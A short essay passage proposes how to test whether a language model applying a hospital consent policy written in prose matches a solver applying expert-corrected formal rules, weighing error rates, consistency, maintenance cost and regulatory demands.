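A direct test could start from one such consent policy. One team would give the text to a language model and let it judge cases. Another team would use the same model to draft formal rules, then correct the rules with an expert and apply them with a solver. The researchers would test both systems on the same new cases, including reworded ones and some that the policy's writers hadn't foreseen. They would count serious errors, check how often a repeated case gets the same answer, and record the expert hours each system needs, including a year of updates.

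If the model with the prose policy made serious errors no more often than the solver, the hospital would have little reason to pay for logic. If the formal rules prevented many errors and took days instead of months to write, language models would have removed much of the work of encoding them. Logic might well do better on eligibility and consent forms, and prose on cases involving frightened patients and quarrelling families.

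Sales figures would help too, especially the share of AWS's customers who still maintain their policies after two or three years. Many expert systems of the 1980s failed at that stage. Regulators and insurers would also matter. If they accept test statistics, prose norms may be enough, but a requirement to show that a system can never break a given rule would favour logic.

Better language models improve both approaches, so they won't settle the question by themselves. A model that translates a hospital's consent policy into formal logic without mistakes may also be able to apply the policy without mistakes, and the hospital would then need the formal version only if somebody asked for proof.
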